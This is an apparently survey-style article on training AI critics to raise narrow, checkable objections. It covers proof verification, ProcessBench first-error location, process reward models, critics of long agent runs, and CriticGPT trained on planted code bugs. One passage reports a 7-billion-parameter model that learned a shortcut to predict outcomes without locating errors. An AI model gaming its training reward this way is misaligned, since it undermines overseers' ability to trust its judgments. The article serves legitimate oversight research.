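# Training AI reviewers to make narrow objections instead of blanket verdicts

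## What a narrow objection contains

In research on AI oversight, a critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and writes objections to it. The work may be a proof, a program, a scientific paper or an argument about policy. A critic of papers or code changes is usually called a reviewer. Developers use critics to filter the output of other models, to give those models feedback, and to help people judge work they could not have produced themselves. The need for critics grows as models produce more work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems can now write candidate proofs faster than experts can read them.

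A narrow objection names one claim or step, says what is wrong with it, and states how far the consequences of the fault extend. A blanket verdict judges the whole work (correct or incorrect, accept or reject) without naming a particular fault. Researchers have mostly tried to get critics to find faults and to stop inventing them, and have hardly measured whether a critic can correctly state what it does not dispute.

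### A worked example

Take the claim that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6, with this proof:

1. One of the three integers is even.
2. One of them is divisible by 3.
3. A number divisible by *a* and by *b* is divisible by *ab*.
4. So the product, being divisible by 2 and by 3, is divisible by 6.

Step 3 is false as stated, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The rule does hold whenever *a* and *b* share no factor larger than 1, as is the case for 2 and 3. The claim is therefore true, and adding that condition to step 3 fixes the proof.

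When a proof contains an error, a critic that answers "the proof is wrong" is technically correct, but the author does not learn where to look, and a reader may doubt the claim as well as the proof. A narrow objection to the same proof has five parts. The right-hand column below, read from top to bottom, gives the whole objection.

| Part | What it supplies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact claim in dispute | Step 3. |
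| Charge | What is wrong with it | It is false as a general rule. |
| Witness | Evidence that someone else can check | 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. |
| Consequence | What the fault does to the conclusion | The conclusion survives, because 2 and 3 share no factor. |
| Scope statement | Where the other steps stand | I checked steps 1 and 2 and accept them. Step 4 follows once step 3 has its condition. |

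A narrow objection must target the claim the author actually made, including its conditions. Nie and colleagues prompt their error-finding model to quote the disputed text word for word, then fill in separate fields for the challenged claim, the issue and the impact. A narrow objection can also apply to an entire answer. For example, if the task is to find all solutions of an equation and the answer gives three examples, no single sentence is at fault. For such cases the prompt allows the location "whole solution", and the model must compare what the question requires with what the answer establishes.

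The charge is either that the claim is false or that it is unsupported. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) has its verifier choose between a "Critical Error", which covers false statements and fallacies, and a "Justification Gap", where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. Step 3 above is a Critical Error. If the author had gone straight from steps 1 and 2 to step 4, the charge would be a Justification Gap, and a critic that called step 4 false would be overreaching.

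A witness lets another reader check an objection without redoing the critic's work. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, lets a checking agent mark a step as flawed only if it can produce a witness, such as an exact false statement or a theorem that the proof demonstrably misapplies. A witness can still be irrelevant to the step it is meant to refute. If step 3 of the divisibility proof had included the condition, the number 12 would not be a counterexample, because 4 and 6 share the factor 2. Sun's logs contain the same mistake in a research-level case. The agent marked a step in a valid topology proof as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict its formula. It withdrew the objection after rereading the source and finding that the theorem concerned a different construction.

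Blanket verdicts lose the most information about a fault's consequence. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the verifier to look for concrete repairs and to return INCORRECT if the proof needs any. The verifier has to describe the repairs, but the divisibility proof still gets the same verdict as a hopeless one. A prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) separates such cases by telling the verifier to sort faults into genuine gaps, which need a substantial new argument; acceptable elisions, where the author skipped routine work; and local repairs, where the justification is wrong but a little work fixes it, as in Step 3.

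A fault in a contest solution that Nie and colleagues re-examined had a worse outcome. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the false claim that every interior cut runs all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. A counterexample is a square whose upper half is one piece and whose lower half is two squares side by side, because the vertical cut between those two squares stops in the middle. Later steps of the solution count moves along the supposed strips, so the proof fails and a local repair cannot fix it. Nie and colleagues changed the solution's label from valid to invalid, though the theorem itself was never in question.

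### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose the critic had written only the first four parts of its objection. After fixing step 3, the author still wouldn't know whether the proof was finished. The critic might have checked steps 1 and 2 and found them sound, or it might have stopped reading as soon as it found something to report. An empty report is ambiguous in the same way, because it can come from a careful reading or a lazy one.

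Nie and colleagues' prompts don't resolve this doubt, because they request a list of errors and nothing about the remaining steps. Huang and Yang's verifier writes a log that justifies its assessment of every step, briefly if the step is correct. When it finds a justification gap, it assumes the disputed conclusion is true and continues. When it finds a critical error, it skips whatever depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. A reader can work out most of a scope statement from such a log.

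Sun's agent comes close to writing a narrow objection outright, because it labels each step VERIFIED, FLAWED or OPEN. However, every step starts as OPEN and stays OPEN if the agent tries to verify it and fails, so the label doesn't show whether the agent has checked the step. The agent also rejects a proof after five rounds without progress, and it may then have no flawed step to point to.

If a critic says "I accept step 2" and step 2 is faulty, this may do more damage than saying nothing about the step, because the author now has a reason to stop checking it.

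### Attacks on the support and attacks on the conclusion

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963) explored the difference between a broken proof and a false theorem through an imaginary classroom discussion of Euler's conjecture. The conjecture is that for any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The teacher's proof removes one face, stretches the rest into a flat network, cuts it into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time. It relies on the lemma that taking away a triangle also removes either one edge, or two edges and a vertex. A pupil points out that taking a triangle from the middle of the network removes no edges or vertices.

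That refutes the lemma but not the conjecture, because the flattened solid in the example was a cube, and for a cube 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos calls an example that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, and one that refutes the main conjecture a global counterexample. The number 12 in the divisibility proof is a local counterexample but not a global one. The teacher declines to scrap the proof ("Criticism is not necessarily destruction") and restricts the lemma to triangles on the boundary. The pupil then refutes the repaired lemma too, by removing boundary triangles in an order that splits the network in two, which shows that a repair needs checking like any other step.

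A counterexample can also be both local and global. Lakatos's example is a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, which cannot be stretched flat and for which the sum is 4. In arithmetic, if someone uses step 3 to prove that every number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24, then 12 refutes both the rule and the conclusion. Gregory Currie, writing on Lakatos, describes the remaining possibility, an example that refutes the conclusion but none of the stated premises. The proof must then rest on a hidden lemma. If the false proof about 24 had omitted step 3, the number 12 would contradict no written premise, and the critic would have to find the unstated rule and object to it.

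Most arguments outside mathematics are not proofs, and the philosopher John Pollock draws a parallel distinction for them in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Defeasible reasoning gives good grounds for a conclusion that later information can still overturn. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny a belief itself. A black swan is a rebutting defeater of the belief that all swans are white, and so is a statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for a belief without giving a reason to think it false. If Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent, he removes the reason for believing Herbert but gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by luck.

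Pollock's terms fit proofs only loosely. He defined them for defeasible inferences, whereas in a valid deduction nobody can reject the conclusion without rejecting a premise. The objection to step 3 does reject a premise, but like an undercutting objection, it removes the conclusion's support without showing the conclusion to be false. In empirical work, reviewers can easily confuse undercutting with rebutting. A reviewer who writes "the sample was too small, so the drug does not work" has drawn a rebutting conclusion from undercutting evidence.

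In Pollock's account, an argument stands again when the objection to it is defeated. In his example, Simon's remark defeats Herbert's testimony, which restores the original argument from the white swans already observed. Similarly, an author can restore a challenged step by showing that the critic's evidence does not bear on it.

### Counting right and wrong objections

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are right. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic finds. A false alarm is an objection to something that is sound.

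Suppose a manuscript has forty steps, five of them faulty, and a critic raises eight objections. Four are right, each about a different fault. Three are false alarms about sound steps, and one identifies the fifth faulty step but gives a mistaken reason, so it doesn't count as correct. Precision is 4 out of 8, or 50 percent, and recall is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. A more cautious critic might raise only two objections, both right, for a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 40 percent. Which critic is more useful depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how long it takes someone to dismiss a false alarm.

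Precision and recall both depend on what counts as one item. If a critic answers "wrong" for all ten proofs in a set and eight of them are faulty, scoring whole proofs gives it 100 percent recall and 80 percent precision, even though it has not located a single fault. Scoring individual objections prevents this, but it does not assess the scope statement, which needs a separate measure.

### Why overseers want narrow objections

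People who oversee AI systems often have to judge the work of models that know more than they do. A narrow objection gives them less to check. A reader can check the objection to step 3 by dividing 12 by three numbers, without being able to write the proof. Researchers study this situation by having weaker models judge stronger ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions with the errors marked for such studies.

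Nie and colleagues measured the difference with a single model, gpt-oss-120b, on 94 solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Their metric was AUROC, the chance that a scoring method ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one; guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. However, the two scores are based on different answer keys. Humans labelled the solutions, while a stronger AI model decided which of the proposed errors were real and serious. Some of the gain may come from the two models agreeing with each other, so the 0.90 is encouraging but not exact.

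Authors can act on a narrow objection. Nie and colleagues ran their system with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. After revision, the papers' main conclusions still held. A critic limited to blanket verdicts could have called every paper "incorrect" and been right, but it would have badly misled readers about what the papers had achieved.

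In Huang and Yang's system, the verifier's list of faults goes back to the model that wrote the proof, which revises it and resubmits. With this loop, each of three models solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models had scored between 21 and 38 percent when each picked the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang did not test how much of the gain came from the form of the objections rather than the extra rounds of work.

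Finally, a reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and others can notice this only if the reviewer states the reason. Sun ran the checking agent ten times on a flawed proof by Aletheia, an AI mathematics agent. The proof relied on a false general rule about how a certain topological quantity multiplies. The agent correctly rejected the proof nine times, but where it marked the step as flawed, it objected that the step contradicted earlier statements. The step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction, so an author could have rightly dismissed the objection and left the false rule in the proof.

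## Locating the first wrong step

The most direct test of whether a critic can direct an objection at the right step is to give it a solution in numbered steps and ask for the number of the first wrong one, or for "all correct" if there is none. This answer leaves out most of a narrow objection, including the charge, the witness and the consequence. But a program can score it by comparing it with the human experts' answer, which makes it practical to study the task on thousands of solutions.

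### Why the first error

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, give an example of a flawed solution. The problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small language model answered, in condensed form:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Because cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Because cos(−θ) = cos θ, cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
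5. So *n* = 28.

Step 3 is the first wrong step. The correct rule has a minus sign, cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the right answer is 152. The later steps are hard to label because step 4 is true but continues a mistaken line of reasoning, and step 5 is false but follows from the steps before it. Two experts could label both steps differently while agreeing on the mathematics, so Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error.

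Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the difficulty by labelling prefixes of a solution (its steps from the first up to a given point) instead of single steps. A prefix is wrong if it contains an error, so every longer prefix is wrong too. The label can therefore change only once, at the first wrong step.

A critic that names step 3 as the first wrong step also claims that steps 1 and 2 are sound, so its answer partly states its scope. The critic makes no claim about steps 4 and 5. If the solution contained a second, unrelated error, the critic would get full marks without finding it, and the author would need another round of review. The critic would also get full marks if it chose step 3 for a bad reason.

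### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder, contest-style problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors arose naturally. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step. Three of them had to agree, and if the first three did not, Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more. They discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases on which a careful critic might reasonably be unsure.

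The annotations also show that a correct final answer does not reliably mean every step is correct. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step in GSM8K and 51.8 percent did in Omni-MATH.

In all, 2,221 of the solutions are flawed and 1,179 are sound. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it clears. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Zheng and colleagues call it F1, a name that usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but here both ingredients are accuracies. Three invented critics show why they do not simply count correct answers:

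| Critic | Flawed solutions located | Sound solutions cleared | Correct answers overall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 90% | 0% | 59% | 0 |
| Objects too readily | 80% | 20% | 59% | 32 |
| Balanced | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60 |

The three critics have almost equal overall accuracy. However, the first objects to every sound solution, so its F1 is zero no matter how well it locates real errors. A critic that accepts every solution also has an F1 of zero.

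F1 treats naming a step before the first error the same as naming one after it, though naming a later step may do more damage. On the cosine problem, a critic that names step 2 objects to a sound step, and one that names step 4 wrongly clears step 3.

In the original tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared newer models in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-5.4-Instruct averaged 79.4, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 79.3, and a small model they had trained for the task reached 85.2. The o1-mini result was still the highest in their comparison. Models have advanced a great deal since o1-mini, so these numbers probably understate what the best current models could do with suitable prompting and time to reason. Scores still fall on harder problems. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 89.8 on GSM8K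 and 69.1 on Omni-MATH.

An earlier dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake (2023), posed the same task on puzzles such as sorting words. It tested models that are now obsolete and matters mainly as a forerunner. FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, extends the study of error location beyond mathematics. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and include both sound and flawed solutions. Frontier models differed widely in how well they criticised these solutions, so researchers can pair weaker judges with stronger models.

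### Where training labels come from

Experts can label a test set of a few thousand solutions, but training usually takes more labels than they can supply at reasonable cost. Much of the research is therefore about cheaper ways to identify wrong steps. Many of the resulting critics are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often without explanation.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. People marked the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems as right, wrong or neutral, with neutral meaning that a step was not incorrect but made no progress. This method assumes that annotators notice errors and agree on what counts as one. ProcessBench suggests that agreement is limited on hard problems, since its first three experts agreed on only 48 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained after filtering. Developers must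 also decide how to treat neutral steps. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts them as right, which teaches a critic not to object to a step merely because it makes no progress.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaces the annotator with a program that cuts the solution off after each step and has a model complete the rest several times. The step gets a good label if the completions reach the known final answer. This assumes that a model can finish correctly from a right step but not from a wrong one, and either assumption can fail. On the cosine problem, a model continuing from step 3 might correct the missing minus sign and arrive at 152, which would make the wrong step look right. On an olympiad problem, the model may fail from every step, so even a correct first step would look wrong.

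In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. The paper is about self-correction rather than step labels, but a method that labels steps using only final answers would count each of these recoveries as evidence that the planted error was a sound step.

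Yang and colleagues use a stricter version of the continuation method. They accept a step as the first error only if every continuation from it and from all later steps fails, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed. They discard flawed solutions in which no step meets this test. They keep a solution with a correct answer only if more than half of the continuations from each step succeed. These rules remove many doubtful labels, but they also mean the critic is trained on solutions where the shift from success to failure is unusually clear.

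Jia and colleagues train on final answers alone, without continuations. Their process reward model estimates, for each opening of a solution, the probability that it already contains an error. A solution is wrong if any of its openings is wrong, so they tried using the highest of these probabilities as the verdict on the whole solution and training it to match the final answer. The model stopped giving useful estimates for individual steps. Because the last opening is the entire solution, the model could give a correct blanket verdict there and meaningless values everywhere else.

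To prevent this, they replaced the maximum with a weighted average that includes every opening but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated probability of error. With the same base model and training solutions, this scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels. The method still assumes that a solution with a right answer has only right steps, but in the Omni-MATH annotations, about half of such solutions contain a wrong step.

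#### Written critiques

A critic that explains its judgment before giving it can use the explanation to work out the problem. Yang and colleagues noticed that ordinary models mostly repeat a step's own calculation and then approve it. To build better examples, they asked a large model to criticise each step separately, then criticise it again, either by checking the step in a different way or by looking for flaws in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second round of judgments matched the human labels on every step. In the resulting data, the first critique had misjudged 14 percent of the wrong steps, and the second had corrected those errors.

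They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 of these critiques, each of which stops at the first wrong step. They then applied a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and training raises the probability of critiques that earn more than the group's average reward. A critique earned 1 if it identified the first wrong step or correctly judged that the solution had no errors, and 0 otherwise.

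The reward does not depend on the explanation, so a critique with a bad explanation can still earn it. A separate experiment suggests that the explanations had some value. Yang and colleagues gave the critiques to the model that had written the solutions and asked it to revise the solutions judged wrong. Its accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 74.0 to 77.2 percent. With critiques from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, it fell to 72.2 percent, because more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

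#### Rewarding only the verdict

Fan and colleagues' method, called TIPS, also has the model reason in writing. The model then labels every step and predicts whether the solution's outcome is correct. Only this last prediction earns a reward, but training reinforces the whole response, including the step labels. The hope is that responses which check the steps properly will more often get the outcome right. Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality:

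I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information the written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's internal state R held before writing. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome D is before the reasoning starts. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. If the outcome is hard to guess, the model usually gets it right, and the step labels largely determine it, then the reasoning must contain information about those labels.

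The outcome has only two possible values, so the right side of the inequality cannot exceed one bit. One bit is enough to tell that some step is wrong, but identifying one of eight equally likely steps takes three. The inequality therefore does not guarantee that the critic finds the faulty step, and the case for TIPS rests on its experiments.

In those experiments, training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised one 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. In the first pass through the data, a sister model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but only 0.7 when it had to give them without reasoning. TIPS failed on an older 7-billion-parameter model, which kept improving at predicting outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently learned a shortcut for detecting wrong solutions without locating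 the error.

#### Training without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) locate the first wrong step without step labels or known answers. They guess where the error is, write a plus sign after each step before it and a minus sign after the wrong step, and measure the probability an ordinary language model assigns to those signs. The higher the probability, the more plausible the guess. Scoring each solution separately gives a simple baseline. The full method places several marked solutions in one prompt, so that the model reads the earlier ones as examples when it judges the later ones. They then train a process reward model to choose error locations that score well together.

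The method assumes that the language model already recognises most errors, and it cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. The joint score could also be very high when all the solutions in a prompt were assigned the same error location, regardless of where their errors really were, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

#### Comparing the labels

The table gives average ProcessBench scores for these approaches. Figures in brackets are for the same model before training or, in the last row, for the baseline that judges each solution separately. The first two rows come from Fan and colleagues' comparison.

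| Source of the training signal | Model trained | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Success of continuations (Math-Shepherd) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.9 |
| Written critiques, then human labels (DeepCritic) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66 (33) |
| Written critiques, then strict continuation labels (DeepCritic) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62 (33) |
| Outcome only, with written reasoning (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.2 (60.3) |
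| No labels | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 (37) |

The starting models differ too much to rank the methods from this table. The first two rows are more comparable, and the gap between them is widest on hard problems. Human labels led to a score of 68.2 on GSM8K, compared with 62.5 for continuation labels. On Omni-MATH, the scores were 44.3 and 7.7. Continuation labels should be least reliable where the model has the most trouble finishing a solution, but the two training sets also contain different solutions.

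The gap nearly closes in the DeepCritic rows, even though the human-labelled set was almost three times as large. This may be partly because DeepCritic had already learned from critiques filtered by human labels before it saw any continuation labels. Its stricter rule for accepting a label may also have helped.

### Long runs by AI agents

The solutions in ProcessBench average fewer than ten steps, but an AI agent repairing software or operating a computer may take a hundred, each consisting of a thought, an action and the environment's response. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected real runs like these and asked annotators to find the first mistake. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

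In their data on software engineering runs, 40.4 percent of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0 percent of those that followed a correct one, which is a practical reason to care about the first error. The data also show that about 43 percent of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually. A critic that must name a first wrong step has no right answer for those runs.

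Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models as critics on the runs that had an identifiable first mistake. The best located it in 26.8 percent of software runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9 percent of software runs and came within three steps in 48.7 percent. When asked only whether a software run had gone wrong, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were good. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32 percent of the failed runs.

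#### How Scout's reward works

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a critic with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run. They first fine-tuned it on explanations written by a larger model that had been given the correct labels. They then applied reinforcement learning, where the difficulty was choosing the reward.

The strictest rule rewards an analysis only if every label is right. If a critic labels each step of a 30-step run correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it labels the whole run correctly about 4 percent of the time. Scout's training compares four analyses of the same run, and in about 84 percent of such groups none of the four would be perfect. All four would get zero reward, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison, even if one analysis was much better than the others.

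A more forgiving score averages the share of sound steps that the critic accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches. But about nine in ten steps in the training data are sound, and a critic that accepts every step still averages 0.5, with 1 on the first share and 0 on the second.

Rahman and colleagues instead multiply the share of sound steps the critic accepts by the share of wrong steps it catches. On a run with 27 sound steps and 3 wrong ones, a critic that accepts everything now gets 0. A critic that catches two of the wrong steps and raises three false alarms gets 24/27 × 2/3, or about 0.59. The product is still zero until the critic catches at least one mistake, so they also reward it for judging correctly whether the run contains any mistakes. The product makes up 70 percent of the reward and this overall judgment 30 percent. On a run without mistakes, the product is undefined,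 and the critic earns the 70 percent only if it accepts every step.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates the first mistake better than the frontier models do. They also used Scout to choose among an agent's several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the attempts Scout chose succeeded on 90.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 84.3 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts.

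A critic can evidently tell good solutions from bad ones without being able to locate the errors, so choosing well is only indirect evidence that it can find the first wrong step. Gadetsky and colleagues used process reward models to pick the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. The model trained on PRM800K and the one from Math-Shepherd both led to 60.4 percent accuracy, although Zheng and colleagues had measured their ProcessBench scores for locating errors at 56.5 and 31.5, respectively.

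### Testing a flagged step by solving again

Researchers can test whether a critic has found a real error even when no expert has labelled the solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reason that if the flagged step is the error, a model should succeed more often when it restarts just before that step than just after it. Their test uses the same continuations as Math-Shepherd, but to check a critic's choice instead of labelling every step.

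The critic in their study reads a solution and outputs only the probability that each step is the first error and the probability that there is no error. They applied it to 800 failed answers by a small model, then had that model retry each problem four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it.

| Who chose the step | Success from just before | Success from just after |
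|---|---|---|
| The trained critic | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| An untrained critic built on the same base model | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Including the step the critic flagged roughly halved the chance of success, while including a random step made no real difference. This is good evidence that the critic tends to flag steps that matter. It does not prove that each flagged step is false, because a true step can also lower the success rate by leading the solver into a harder calculation. The 6.9 percent again shows that a model can reach the right answer after a bad step.

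On ProcessBench, the critic scored 77.2, compared with 72.2 for a process reward model trained specifically on steps. The critic had the advantage of size, with about 26 billion parameters to the other model's 7 billion. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for FuturixAI, the company that built the critic.

They then used the critic's probabilities to give failed solutions partial credit. If the critic is certain that the first error is in step 4 of 5, three-fifths of the solution came before the error, and the solution earns half of that, or 0.3. This is meant for problems so hard that all of a model's attempts fail. Rewarding only right answers would give them all zero, while partial credit lets training favour the attempts that got further. A small model trained this way on hard problems later solved 75.7 percent of a standard test set, compared with 75.3 percent for one rewarded only for right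 answers. That difference is well within chance, so the experiment does not show that crediting the steps before the first error produces a better problem solver.

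## Training critics on planted bugs and deciding how much they should object

A critic that writes its objections in words is harder to train than one that only outputs a step number, which can learn from an answer key. Someone has to judge the written objections, and that person may not know whether the work contains a fault. Researchers at OpenAI addressed this by having people insert bugs into code on purpose. Their critics found more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also objected to code that was fine. Much of the later research is about how readily a critic should object.

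### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary set a story about a quiet king in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading. Readers spotted the intended flaw in these 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent without, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

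The same models also learned the simpler task of answering yes or no to whether a summary contains any flaw. To compare this ability with critiquing, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question, then chose the better one in two ways. One used the model's own yes-or-no score, and the other used its critiques, after a person had checked whether each was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the score picks better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it does not explain.

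Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, and it did not shrink in larger models. They also found one for a logic puzzle in which the critique had to name a condition the answer violated. But the critiques did better than the score on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension task.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, so part of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. A suspicion based on style could often be right, but a critic couldn't turn it into a narrow objection because it isn't about any claim in the summary.

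Developers have to decide what a critic should do when it suspects an error it cannot identify. Suppose it gives a proof an 80 percent chance of containing one. If it may report only specific errors, it has to leave out a suspicion that is probably right. Requiring it to name an error may lead it to invent one. It would be better for the critic to put the suspicion in its scope statement, where it could write that it found no error in step 4 but does not accept the step either. The author then knows which step to recheck and does not have to answer a false objection.

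### How CriticGPT learned to review code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews short Python programs. It writes comments and attaches each one to a quotation from the code, so every objection has a target. The training had five steps:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, the program should make *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changes it so that all *n* entries refer to the same list, and adding an item to one adds it to all of them.
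2. The contractor describes the bug in the words of a reviewer who has just caught it. The contractor also runs an existing critic on the program three times, and should make the bug harder to find if the critic catches it every time.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. Using scales from 1 to 7, the contractor rates whether each critique mentions the planted bug, whether it misses another severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it is, and how good it is overall compared with the others.
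4. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques the reward model scores highly.

#### Why planting bugs helped

When a bug has been planted, a rater can start by checking whether the critique found it. Without a known bug, the rater effectively has to review the program from scratch to work out whether an obscure complaint is right and whether the critique missed something worse. Many programs also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the reward model little about finding one.

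The ratings support this explanation. Raters agreed with each other more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on unaltered programs. In a comparison judged by GPT-4 rather than people, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements about unaltered programs produced a poor reward model.

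The same method could work wherever someone can hide a fault in a known place, including in scientific papers. Its weakness is that planted bugs differ from natural ones. The contractors' bugs were more severe and harder to find than the errors people had already noticed in ChatGPT's code, and CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error the contractors had rarely planted.

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant more natural bugs, and others have since done something similar for models that repair code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a bug-planting model most when the repairing model's success rate is low but above zero. For *BugPilot* (2025), Sonwane, White and colleagues asked coding agents to add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents accidentally introduced. Training on 1,200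 of these bugs gave results 2 percent better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. Accidental bugs might also improve the training of critics, but neither project trained a critic.

#### Results

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on programs with errors that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human contractor's in 63 percent of comparisons. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique more than 80 percent of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on a critique.

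However, CriticGPT invented problems much more often than the contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions had fewer invented problems than the originals, and raters still preferred them to unaided human critiques 60 percent of the time.

A critique can identify a specific bug and still claim too much, as one published example from CriticGPT shows. A program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and objected that a user could get around it with a similarly named folder. This is correct and easy to confirm, because the path of a file in "/safedir2" passes the check. But CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing else. It then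 told the author to fix all of the issues, which gave a matter of taste the same weight as a security hole. The first comment would make a good narrow objection on its own.

Attaching comments to quotations also assumes that the critic can point to the bug. McAleese and colleagues warn that real bugs can be spread across many lines and may be hard to locate or explain. They did not study such cases. The programs they used were also short and could be reviewed without looking at other files.

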